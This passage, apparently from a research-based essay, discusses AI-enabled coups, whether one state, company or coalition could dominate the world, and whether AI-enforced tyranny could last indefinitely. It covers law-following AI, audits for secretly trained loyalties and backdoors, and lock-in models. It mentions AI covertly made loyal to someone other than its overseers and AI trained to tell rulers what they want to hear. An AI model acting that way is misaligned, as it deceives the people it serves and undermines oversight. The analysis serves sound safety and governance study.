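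O'Keefe and his co-authors use the term "AI henchmen" for AI agents that will break the law when instructed to. They want AI agents built to obey the law because punishment afterwards works poorly in government, where legal immunities often protect officials and the state. Punishment would work even worse against somebody who had seized power and appointed the judges. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that before governments give AI agents any official power, they should verify that the agents will obey the law even when instructed not to.

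Under older proposals of this kind, programmers would have had to translate each law into computer code. Current models can read laws and court judgments directly, which makes the idea far more practical. A model trained this way should refuse to attack the country's own power grid in the scenario above, but the training would help much less against the steps that might be legal.

An AI could also be wrong about what the law requires. In a constitutional crisis, a president and a court may each claim that the other is acting illegally, and an AI may have only the information its operators give it. A leader with better AI than everyone else could use it to search for an argument or loophole that would get the army's machines to comply. Some dangerous acts may also be legal. Davidson and colleagues mention that training a secret loyalty into a model might break no law, so they want developers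 to add a separate rule forbidding models from helping with it.

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem that legislators wrote existing laws for humans. Many crimes depend on what a person intended, a test that is hard to apply to a machine. Some actions that are harmless when a person does them also become harmful at the speed and scale of AI. For example, an official who reads one critic's public posts does little damage, but an AI that read everyone's posts could give a ruler a list of every critic in the country.

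A law-following AI needs some way to settle unclear cases, and each option has its own danger. If it follows what the people who wrote its rules meant, those people gain a great deal of power. If it defers to a committee, the committee could use it to stage a coup. If it relies on its own reading, someone might mislead it with a clever loophole. Davidson and colleagues have no complete solution, but recommend testing models on an enormous number of strange and controversial cases. Law-following AI would therefore protect well against openly criminal orders but poorly against a leader who changes the law first.

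### Rules, audits and shared access

Developers can put such limits into a model spec, a document that describes how a model should behave and that they train it to follow. O'Keefe and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading companies were already instructing their agents to obey the law. Davidson and colleagues wrote the same year that existing rules for AI behaviour were not written with coups in mind, because AI was not yet capable enough to help much with one. They want model specs and government contracts to explicitly rule out such help.

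A spec is no protection if someone has secretly trained the model to ignore it. The report recommends audits for hidden loyalties, preferably by outsiders with full access to the model, its training data and the code that produced it. It also recommends security that guards against senior executives as well as hackers, and logs of how people inside the company use its best systems. In an army, no single person should be able to command enough machines to stage a coup.

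The remaining proposal is to share access. If opposition parties, regulators, journalists and auditors could use models as good as the president's, he would have less of an advantage in political strategy. Under the proposal, the public would ideally have access to these general abilities, but the government would strictly oversee AI that designs weapons.

A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards before seizing power. Davidson and colleagues reply that he could not remove all of them alone, and that removing one would alert the people who benefit from it. They also think many would-be autocrats act only when they see an opportunity. This argument is reasonable for protections already in place when the temptation arises, but weaker for protections that a leader would have to agree to in the middle of a war.

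### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A contract dispute tested one of these safeguards in 2026. Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and said that private suppliers should not dictate military operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026). TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'* reports that Anthropic considered today's models too unreliable to make lethal decisions on their own and worried about how AI surveillance would affect civil life. Neither concern was about coups, but surveillance and autonomous force are two of the things a plotter would most want from AI.

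On 27 February, Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Days earlier, he had proposed using emergency production powers to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*.

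Courts have so far reached different conclusions about two separate designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked one in March and ruled on 27 August that it was "illegal and baseless". She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, and that nothing suggested the company would sabotage its own model. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier.

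On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rested on a different rule. Claude's built-in restrictions were central to the decision. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude not to perform tasks the department considered necessary and allowed under the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but said that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She did not think that honestly enforcing restrictions made a contractor the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The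 Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work, but other federal agencies may still use it. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

The department's fear is plausible in general, though Lin found no evidence for it in this case. An army that depends on a company's AI is exposed to whatever the company has put into it, which is also why secret loyalties are dangerous. But Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly, and a government that treats every built-in refusal as a defect would also have to reject AI that refuses unlawful orders. The department could require that a model be available for "any lawful purpose" and still accept one that refuses unlawful orders, but only if it accepted that the model might sometimes disagree with it about what was lawful.

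Davidson and colleagues had counted contract terms among the safeguards that a government cannot change by itself. The Pentagon indeed could not rewrite Anthropic's terms, but it could stop buying from Anthropic. Having several suppliers is meant to protect an army if one of them is disloyal, but it also makes it easier for a government to find a supplier that sets fewer limits. A law that imposed the same limits on every supplier would prevent that, as long as the leader it was meant to restrain could not repeal it.

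## Could one state or company come to control the world?

The Khmer Rouge killed well over a million Cambodians in less than four years, and nobody inside the country was strong enough to stop them. Vietnam invaded at the end of 1978 and drove them from the capital within weeks. An AI-enabled coup could produce an equally brutal government, but if that government ruled only one country, most of humanity would live elsewhere and could still affect what happened there.

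*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) lists several ways the outside world limits a bad state. If its economy stagnates, competitors may overtake it. Other states may invade or intervene, and some of its people may emigrate. Foreign technology may reach it, and the example of happier societies may inspire reform or revolution. These limits can fail, as in North Korea, which one family has ruled since 1948. But humanity could still have a good future while that family rules only one country. A tyranny that ruled the whole world would be a much greater threat to that future, because nobody would be left outside it to resist.

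### Decisive advantage and the singleton

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom wrote that an actor has a decisive strategic advantage if its technology and other strengths are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from this definition, under which a country could have the advantage and choose not to use it. Patell and Guest's *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) uses a stricter version, in which the actor must also be able to keep its position indefinitely.

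Using such an advantage could produce a singleton, which Bostrom defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control major features of its territory, such as taxation.

A singleton could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that humanity or its descendants would eventually form one, and he saw benefits, such as an end to arms races. His main worry was that if a singleton went bad, nothing outside it could correct it. So whether world control would be an existential catastrophe depends on who has control and whether anyone could correct them.

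*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes an extreme case in which a single country, company or even person could end up with almost all global power. Researchers have proposed three main ways this could happen: a small lead in AI might widen by itself, one economy might outgrow all the others, or new weapons might remove the threat of nuclear retaliation.

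### A short lead that grows

A state or company only a few months ahead in AI might come to dominate the world if AI systems did AI research, though such a lead would not normally be enough. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that better systems could help design both their successors and the chips they run on. They could also copy themselves, so the number of AI systems doing research could grow very quickly. The leader would then improve faster than its rivals and extend its lead.

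Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models this with two competing blocs, a leader and a follower. The gap in the quality of their AI, $\Delta x$, is measured on a logarithmic scale and changes at the rate

$$\frac{d(\Delta x)}{dt} = \phi + \lambda\,\Delta x + \beta\,\Delta z$$

Here $\phi$ is the leader's head start, which lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades. $\Delta z$ is the difference in how much AI the two blocs put to work, and $\beta$ is how much they learn from using it. The most important term is $\lambda$. If it is negative, the follower catches up by copying. At −0.25, with the other terms at zero, the gap halves in under three years. If $\lambda$ is positive, AI improves itself faster than rivals can copy it, and at 0.1 the gap doubles about every seven years.

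Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions. The gap eventually closed in about 20% of them. In 39% to 62%, depending on how long the head start was and how quickly investment responded, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income after 20 years. In 96% of these extreme cases, $\lambda$ was positive. In most of the other extreme cases, the leader spent its extra income on computing hardware, which let it use more AI and earn still more.

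These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions and are not forecasts. AI accelerated its own progress in about five-eighths of the simulations because he chose to draw $\lambda$ uniformly from between −0.30 and 0.50. The model also assumes that AI can replace all human labour and works reliably.

His result about timing is more useful. For the runs that had ended in a 100-fold gap, he tested the effect of restricting the leader's technology and hardware once it was five times richer. The strongest restrictions prevented the gap in 93% of the runs where $\lambda$ was negative, but only 12% of those where it was positive. If AI starts to speed up its own development, rivals may therefore have to respond before the economic effects are obvious.

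### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's essay considers whether a country could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anybody, simply because its economy grew much faster. Suppose a country produces 25% of the world's output, roughly the American share today. AI lets it grow by 30% a year while the rest of the world grows by 3%. After $t$ years its share is

$$\frac{0.25 \times 1.3^t}{0.25 \times 1.3^t + 0.75 \times 1.03^t}$$

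This comes to 52% after five years and 77% after ten, and it passes 99% after about 25. The example assumes that both growth rates stay constant, nobody else gets the technology, no one intervenes, and the country can find enough energy and materials.

Growth of 30% a year would be extraordinary. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* uses that rate as the threshold for "explosive" growth of the world economy, and notes that output per person in the most advanced countries has grown by about 2% a year since 1900. RAND separately used a model to estimate that adopting AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If the country in the example grew by 6.8% a year instead of 30%, its share after ten years would be only 32%.

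The length of the lead matters as much as the growth rate. If after two years the rest of the world also began to grow by 30% a year, the country's share would stop rising at 35%.

Forethought's main argument is that a lead might keep growing even after everyone had the technology. AI and robots would let an economy turn output into more labour, which would produce more output, so growth itself would speed up. The essay illustrates this with

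$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is an economy's starting size and $k$ sets how strongly growth depends on size. Take two economies of size 2 and 1 that don't trade, and let $k$ be 0.05. The larger one starts out growing at 10% a year and the smaller one at 5%. After five years the larger economy is three times the size of the smaller one, and after nine years it is 11 times the size. After ten years the formula gives it infinite output, so real limits would have to slow it down before then. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth significantly.

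Trade makes it harder for one country to outgrow the rest of the world. Countries that trade freely grow more like a single economy, so the 75% of the world economy outside the leading country could form a bloc and grow faster than it. The leader would need more than half of world output before it could outgrow such a bloc. It would also struggle to stop trading, because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about making chips. Forethought replies that a sudden break might temporarily cut everyone's output to a third and still leave the leader ahead, and that a gradual separation would do less damage.

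A country could also make a temporary lead permanent by claiming resources in space, where almost all of the Sun's energy goes. Less than a billionth of it reaches the Earth. If a country had 90% of world output and claimed 90% of the solar system's resources, it would still have them after its rivals had caught up technologically. Forethought is unsure whether a country could claim more than its existing share, and the idea depends on industry in space that doesn't exist.

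### How quickly could rivals catch up?

Forethought thinks the most convincing objection to its argument is that those who are behind can copy the leader. Japan, South Korea and later China grew faster than the United States for long periods partly because they could adopt technology that others had developed. AI has spread quickly too. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which worked in a similar way. Forethought thinks the announcement of o1 alone made such systems much easier to reproduce.

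An American lead in AI might even build up industry abroad. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their services to foreign manufacturers. For example, an AI might teach workers in German factories to build advanced robots. The American government could ban such sales, but its companies would lose a lot of money and perhaps lose customers to Chinese competitors.

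Rivals could also steal a model. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI companies can't currently stop the most capable governments from doing this. It concludes that a huge lead is unlikely as long as the thieves have enough skill and computing power to use and improve what they steal.

One LessWrong reader replied to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that spying and copying happen at human speed. If AI made the leader's research much faster, its technology might be out of date by the time anyone copied it, and its defences against hackers might improve too. This is a good reason not to measure a lead only in months. MacAskill and Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think AI could produce a century of technological progress in a decade. At that speed, a four-month lag like the one between o1 and R1 would equal more than three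 years of progress at the old rate. R1 appeared so soon after o1 that it is evidence leads were hard to keep in 2024 and 2025, but it is weaker evidence about a time when AI does most of the research.

### Turning better AI into power

Better AI would not make a country powerful until somebody used it for something. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report by Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, argues that neither the United States nor China would automatically dominate the other by building AGI. The country would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and in some cases this might prove unworkable. Stokes describes five ways AGI could change the balance of power:

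- faster economic growth and greater productive capacity;
- influence over the information people receive;
- new military capabilities;
- large-scale loss of control over AI;
- political effects that follow from the other changes.

Building AGI first could weaken a country. It might be the first to lose control of its systems, for example, or face unrest from workers who had lost their jobs. Stokes recommends that the United States prepare to steal or reverse-engineer AGI if China gets it first, which makes sense only if a lead can be undone.

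Armed forces may be slow to change. Danzig, the former navy secretary who led the study of Aum Shinrikyo, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared an army that can't absorb AI to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. Factories were similarly slow to adapt to electricity. At first they used it only to replace their central source of mechanical power, and missed much of what it could do.

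The CNAS report is a strong argument against the view that building AGI first would be enough for a country to win. It is less effective against Sytsma's model, which already separates the quality of AI from its use. AI might also help with its own adoption, by redesigning factories or writing military software. Stokes calls his analysis "informed speculation", and it cannot yet be tested because no country has had AGI.

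### The obstacle of nuclear weapons

Even a country with 77% of the world's output could not safely give orders to a rival that might destroy its cities. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) therefore treats a decisive military advantage as requiring the ability to undermine nuclear retaliation. It considers superintelligence the clearest case in which a country might gain such an advantage. If AI instead spread gradually through many economies, as the technologies of the industrial revolution did, the country leading its development might not gain one.

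In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that AI might locate every mobile launcher or make a missile defence that could stop any retaliation. They compare a country with sole possession of superintelligence to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison is weak because the conquistadors had many thousands of local allies, smallpox killed large numbers of their enemies, and the Aztecs could not strike back at Spain. It is weaker still if, as Fearon argues, a well-prepared nuclear power could keep enough weapons safe to retaliate.

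Economic growth might eventually overcome this obstacle. If a leader had 100 times its rival's income and invested 10% of it in hardware, its annual spending on hardware would be ten times the rival's entire output. Some of that could pay for interceptors and sensors in numbers the rival could not match. But these might not work against every submarine and decoy, and the rival might attack before they were ready.

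### The fear of being trampled

Other countries might fear domination long before it was possible. Patell and Guest call the worst case "trampling", in which the United States uses a decisive advantage from AI to threaten another country's survival. They doubt such an advantage is achievable but think fear of it could still lead to a preventive war. They ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would hold back.

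Two problems make this difficult. The first is the commitment problem, which is worst for a country that has become vastly richer and stronger. The second is that the country's intentions may change, because new leaders take office or power changes the old ones. An AI-enabled coup would be an extreme example, since the people who made the promise might no longer be in charge.

Making a sacrifice to show good intentions doesn't solve the first problem. Suppose avoiding a preventive war is worth 10 to a peaceful United States, and 15 to an aggressive one because it would also get the chance to dominate its rivals later. The aggressive version would make any sacrifice that the peaceful version would, so rivals couldn't use the sacrifice to tell which version they faced.

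The assurance has to make violating other countries' sovereignty impossible or harmful to the violator. Congress could demand a say before any first strike, but American voters might not punish a president who broke a promise to an adversary. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into their model specs, but other governments would find this hard to verify, as they would the rules Delaney suggested. An AI that refused to help with an attack might also invent something that people could use to attack without its help.

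Patell and Guest also consider more speculative ideas. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. Or it could build weapons that can only fire in response to aggression. They admit that the United States would be very unlikely to accept such limits today.

Weaker assurances might still help, because rivals would be uncertain about the danger. Suppose Chinese leaders think there is a 50% chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that it would then trample China. The overall chance of China being trampled is then 12.5%. Assurances that cut the last figure to 20% would reduce the overall chance to 5%. That might be low enough to keep China from attacking, especially if it also expected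 to catch up within a few years.

### A state, a company or a coalition

| Candidate | Main strength | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| State | Has an army and can forbid the sale of technology abroad | Probably has less than half of world output, and its companies want foreign customers |
| Company | Can coordinate its own decisions more easily | Has no army and few factories, and needs a government to leave it alone |
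| Coalition | May already have more than half of world output | Members may disagree, or fear that the others will exclude them later |

Forethought thinks that a company is the least likely of these to outgrow the world, though it calls the possibility "surprisingly plausible". The company would first need a monopoly on the best AI. It would then have to build up more physical capital, such as factories and machines, than the rest of the world's $400 trillion before a competitor caught up. If it started with $1 trillion and had nine months, its capital would have to double every month:

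$$1 \times 2^9 = 512$$

Forethought estimates that physical capital would double about once a year soon after AGI, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. According to a later note on the essay, faster doubling is more plausible if AI has first improved itself a great deal. The company's government would also have strong reasons to intervene. Foreign governments might act before finding out whether it did, since they may see a company as part of its country's power. Patell and Guest mention that Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, this way.

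A state has the force a company lacks, but it would need to control its companies closely to stop technology from spreading. Forethought suggests such control would be easier for a group that had seized power in a coup and put obedient AI in charge of the government and economy. It would be harder for a democracy, because many citizens would object to making themselves and friendly countries poorer for the sake of dominance.

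Forethought considers a coalition the most likely candidate. The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output and restrict exports of AI chips to China, and they could extend those restrictions to AGI. But if 51 equal members of a group of 100 could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Members who foresaw this might refuse to take part. A shared ideology or enforceable promises could reassure them.

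Supporters of a democratic coalition hope it would use its lead to press other countries to give up dangerous AI, and perhaps to promote democratic reform. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) questions whether the winner would remain stable. An engineer might have put a secret backdoor into the AI, and any group that controlled a superintelligence would be powerful enough to ignore elections and courts. A democratic coalition could therefore win control of the world and then lose it to a few people in one of its governments or companies.

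## Could rule enforced by AI last indefinitely, and what would be lost?

The Nazis spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it lasted twelve years. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, but within a few years their successors were killing far fewer people. If every tyranny weakened this quickly, a dictator who controlled the world would cause terrible suffering without ruining humanity's long-term future.

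In "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were bound to be short-lived or ended quickly by luck. By "totalitarian" he means governments that try to transform how people think and behave, usually through an official ideology, a single party and police terror. Ordinary dictatorships have more modest aims and have often lasted much longer. There are few totalitarian regimes to study, and Caplan counts the linked collapses of the Soviet bloc as basically one case. But he concludes that most of the evidence suggests their quick end was luck.

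### What has ended tyrannies

Caplan begins with four ways a ruling group can fall, taken from George Orwell's novel *1984*: foreigners conquer it, its misrule drives the masses to revolt, a discontented group just below the top grows too strong, or the rulers lose the will to govern. He pays most attention to a further danger, the death of the leader, because a successor may have different aims.

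Nazi rule ended only because other countries defeated Germany. According to Caplan, Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy than he did. Some officers tried to kill him in 1944, but by then Germany was losing the war. If Hitler had been more cautious abroad, he would probably have stayed in power for life.

In the Soviet Union and China, change came with new leaders. After Stalin died in 1953, Nikita Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers and let some of Stalin's critics publish. Later leaders stopped public discussion of the party's crimes. As they aged, they struggled to find a reliable veteran of the Stalin years to take over, and in 1985 they chose the 54-year-old Mikhail Gorbachev. He lost control of his reforms, and the Soviet Union broke up six years later. In China, Deng Xiaoping won the power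 struggle that followed Mao's death in 1976 and began moving towards a market economy.

To explain why communist regimes reformed, Caplan puts more weight on leaders' beliefs than on popular anger. Senior officials could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. Popular anger explains little, because communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and reform began when conditions were comparatively good. A regime can protect its officials' beliefs by cutting off contact with other countries, as North Korea has done, but then it misses foreign ideas and falls behind its rivals.

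Splits among powerful people can also end a dictatorship. Caplan's lecture notes explain that almost every dictator in history has had to share influence with others or risk a coup.

A totalitarian government of the whole world would have no freer neighbours that could overtake it or make its officials doubt it. In a post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gave a 5% chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years, though he admitted that this involved guesswork.

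Ancient Egypt is a weak precedent for indefinite rule by one actor. When Caplan published extracts from his chapter on Econlib (2005), a reader suggested it as a state that had lasted for thousands of years because nothing outside it forced change. But its central government broke down several times and about thirty dynasties came and went. Its way of governing lasted much longer than any ruler's family or aims.

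### What obedient AI would change

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AGI could remove most of these limits. "Lock-in" means that nobody can displace a ruler, an institution or a set of values for a very long time. They think an institution run by AGI could pursue almost any set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, if it faced no stronger opponent. They claim that this would be feasible, not that it is likely, and assume developers learn to make AI reliably pursue the goals it is given.

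The argument starts with how a regime could preserve its aims. A dying ruler can only teach his aims to successors, who will understand them a little differently and may not share them. An AI trained to pursue those aims is a file that a computer can copy exactly.

Files do get damaged, but error correction makes lasting damage very unlikely. Suppose a regime keeps nine copies in different places and compares them once a year. Wherever they differ, it restores the version that most of them share. If each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong about a particular bit (a single 0 or 1), at least five copies will be wrong about it with a probability of about

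$$\binom{9}{5} \times 0.001^5 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-13}$$

or one in eight trillion. With 19 copies, even a file of a trillion bits would probably stay perfect for billions of years. The calculation assumes that errors occur independently, so it gives no protection against a person who can alter every copy.

The regime would also need officials who would act on the stored values. Copies of the same AI could run the police, the courts and the army, and watch the population and each other. An AI that learned on the job might change, so the regime could regularly compare each official with the original and replace any that had drifted. Unlike human officials, these would not grow old, take bribes or start to doubt the regime after visiting a freer country.

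| What has ended tyrannies | How obedient AI could prevent it | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | AI keeps enforcing the dead ruler's values, or rejects heirs who don't share them | The ruler may want a human heir to be free to choose |
| Splits in the elite | The ruler no longer needs generals or ministers | Somebody still has access to the AI itself |
| Revolt | Machines find the organisers and do the strikers' work | People may find a flaw that all the machines share |
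| Defeat from outside | The regime has already overpowered every other state | Natural disasters, or a province that breaks away |
| Changing beliefs | AI officials keep their original aims | The ruler may change his own mind |

Caplan, writing long before current AI, doubted that better surveillance alone would make totalitarian rule last longer. After Stalin's death, Soviet authorities could keep a whole nation in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The people who endangered the system were officials who privately doubted it, and cameras would do little to expose them. Replacing officials with AI would solve that problem even if the doubters were never identified, because the regime would no longer need their cooperation.

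AI might also make repression more accurate. In Econlib's *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary, Part 6*, Caplan calls Orwell's Thought Police implausibly efficient and notes that real totalitarian regimes heavily persecuted even their loyal followers. If AI made fewer mistakes about who was loyal, obedience would protect people better, so they would have a stronger reason to obey.

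### How small the risk of collapse would have to be

A small yearly chance of collapse adds up over a long time. If a regime has the same chance $h$ of collapsing every year, the chance that it survives for $t$ years is

$$S(t) = (1-h)^t$$

When $h$ is 1%, the regime has an even chance of lasting about 69 years, which happens to be how long the Soviet Union existed. To have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, it would need

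$$h = 1 - 0.5^{1/10{,}000} \approx 0.00007$$

or about 0.007% a year. For a million years, the yearly chance of collapse would have to be about one in 1.4 million.

Removing most of the causes of collapse would not be enough for a regime to last indefinitely. If each of the five causes in the table accounts for a fifth of the 1% annual risk, and AI removed four of them completely, the remaining cause would still leave the regime with only an even chance of lasting about 350 years.

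Nobody knows what $h$ would be for a regime run by AI, and this uncertainty makes very long survival more likely than the average value of $h$ implies. Suppose there is a 90% chance that such regimes collapse at a rate of 1% a year, and a 10% chance that lock-in works and the rate is one in a million a year. The average rate is then about 0.9% a year, at which surviving for 10,000 years would be practically impossible. But the chance of surviving that long is almost 10%, because the regime would probably survive if lock-in worked. If the regime had already lasted 500 years, the probability that lock-in had worked would have risen from 10% to about 94%.

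How long a tyranny must last to count as an existential catastrophe depends on how long humanity could otherwise expect to survive. Ten thousand years is about twice as long as recorded history, but 0.001% of a billion years. A regime that was certain to end after 10,000 years and did no lasting damage might not qualify under Greaves's comparison with extinction.

### What AI does for repression today

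In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues tested whether facial recognition helps the Chinese authorities prevent unrest. They used news reports to identify 9,267 local protests, political demands and threats (of a boycott, for example) between 2014 and 2020. They matched these to about 28,000 contracts that police and other security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

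Local authorities bought more security AI in the quarter after unrest. This made it hard to tell whether the AI reduced unrest, because the places with the most AI were also those where the authorities expected trouble. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, which affects whether people protest but which the police can't control. They used 18 weather measurements, and whether there was unrest elsewhere in China, to predict how much unrest each area would have. Then they checked whether weather that favoured unrest had a smaller effect in areas that had already bought more security AI.

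The weather's effect on unrest was about a quarter smaller where the stock of AI was one standard deviation (a measure of how much areas typically differ) larger. The reduction was about half for AI combined with high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone had no such effect, and AI bought by bodies such as schools, hospitals and public banks made no clear difference. The estimate for AI alone is imprecise, with a 95% interval running from roughly no reduction to nearly half in the simplest version of the analysis.

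AI also replaced some of the people that repression normally requires. Police departments hired fewer officers in the year after they bought AI, and a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. Within two years of winning their first security contract in an area with recent unrest, AI companies had released almost 50% more software, much of it for commercial customers, and had become about three times as likely to start exporting. Repression therefore helped pay for better AI, some of which could make later repression more effective.

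Beraja and colleagues do not claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability, and they say that the cycle they describe is not inevitable. Their study also provides little evidence about permanence, because it measures local unrest from one quarter to the next. If Caplan is right about history, such unrest seldom ends a totalitarian regime. Facial recognition still needs people to make the arrests, and it does not stop senior officials from losing faith. In late 2022, two years after the data end, people in many Chinese cities protested against Covid restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of them within weeks.

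### Could the rulers lose control anyway?

Even people who take lock-in seriously have had doubts about the case for it. Holden Karnofsky argued that this could be the most important century in history, partly because AI might make societies stable for billions of years. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, he picked lock-in as one of the weakest points of his argument and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". At the time he could cite only some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later co-wrote the fuller account with Finnveden and Shulman. That account is much more careful, but its claims about the next million years can't be tested.

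Even perfectly preserved instructions can be unclear. The words of the Fourteenth Amendment to the American constitution have not changed since 1868, but in 1896 the Supreme Court read them as permitting racial segregation, and in 1954 it read them as forbidding segregation in public schools. Finnveden and colleagues discuss preserving a mind as well as a text. An AI that knew the founder's views in detail, or perhaps a simulation of his brain, could answer questions he had never considered. The regime could restart it from the same state each time, so answering one question would not change how it answered the next. A mind from the twenty-first century might badly misunderstand the world of the year 12000, but its mistakes need not threaten the regime if every AI official accepts its answers.

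Rulers who change their minds are a bigger problem for lock-in. If the machines do whatever the ruler wants, a dictator who mellows with age can quickly free his subjects. He could prevent this by ordering the machines to ignore his later orders, but then he would give up control of them. A fanatic might gladly do that, but a man who seized power because he enjoyed it might refuse. Medicine that kept the ruler alive for centuries would postpone the succession but also give him more time to reconsider.

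Still, only one ruler in a long line has to make the choice permanent. Suppose each ruler has a 5% chance of fixing the regime's values forever and a 10% chance of dismantling the regime, and otherwise passes it on unchanged. The chance that lock-in eventually comes first is

$$\frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.10} \approx 33\%$$

So a dictatorship that is easy to reform at first can still become permanent later.

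Rivals inside the regime could also bring it down. If several people had seized power together, each with their own loyal machines, they might fight. A single ruler would be safer, but the engineers who maintained the AI could secretly make it loyal to someone else, or someone could discover a way to subvert it that worked on every copy. Most of this danger would come early, while people were still better than the AI at analysing how it worked and were still needed for some of the regime's work. A regime that survived its first few decades might therefore face a much lower risk afterwards.

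A ruler could also lose power without being overthrown. The computer scientist David Duvenaud pointed out in an interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours that kings once owned everything and had absolute power but ended up as figureheads. He also argued that even AI aligned with particular people or groups could lead civilisation towards outcomes that no one wants, such as growth for its own sake. The comparison with kings is only partly convincing, because they lost power to people whose money and cooperation they needed, whereas a dictator who owned all the AI would need nobody. But he might understand so little of what his machines were doing that he approved whatever they proposed, which would end his rule without freeing anyone else.

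Finally, the regime might face a disaster it had not prepared for. Caplan writes that totalitarian governments are bad at anticipating disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin, for example, ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. AI officials would have no reason to be afraid, though developers might train them, deliberately or by accident, to tell the ruler what he wanted to hear. Caplan adds that such governments are good at tasks they can complete by brute force, such as the Soviet Union's rapid development of nuclear weapons. A regime with robots and backup copies could probably recover from most earthquakes, epidemics and volcanic eruptions. A disaster big enough to destroy its machines everywhere might well kill nearly everyone, in which case the end of the regime would not restore humanity's prospects.

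These objections don't show that AI couldn't keep a regime in power for centuries, but they make it hard to believe confident claims that it could do so for millions of years. The ruler seems the most likely weak point, because lock-in requires him or one of his heirs to want it more than the freedom to change course.

### Would permanent rule be a catastrophe?

A cruel regime that never ended would be the clearest case of existential catastrophe. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* treats it as an example of Ord's "enforced" dystopia that could be as bad as extinction or worse, and Caplan has suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. On Greaves's definition, if extinction makes the value of the future zero, a future with more misery than happiness has negative value, so replacing a good future with it would lose more value than extinction would.

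If a ruler had obedient machines, his treatment of people would depend on what he wanted. Caplan estimates that totalitarian governments killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century. He thinks only a small part of their brutality was necessary to keep power, and that the rest was meant to turn ordinary people into willing servants of the state. A ruler who didn't need servants might leave people alone, but he would also have no practical reason to keep them healthy, educated or even alive.

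A permanent ruler might want his subjects to be comfortable. Ten billion people could live long and pleasant lives on Earth for as long as the planet stays habitable, under a government that forbids new technology and settlement in space. Bostrom would call this permanent stagnation, one of his four kinds of existential catastrophe. Someone who measures a future by the number of good lives in it would consider the loss enormous, because other planets and stars could support far more people. Someone who cares mainly about how well people live, rather than how many there are, might think that little had been lost. Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about population ethics.

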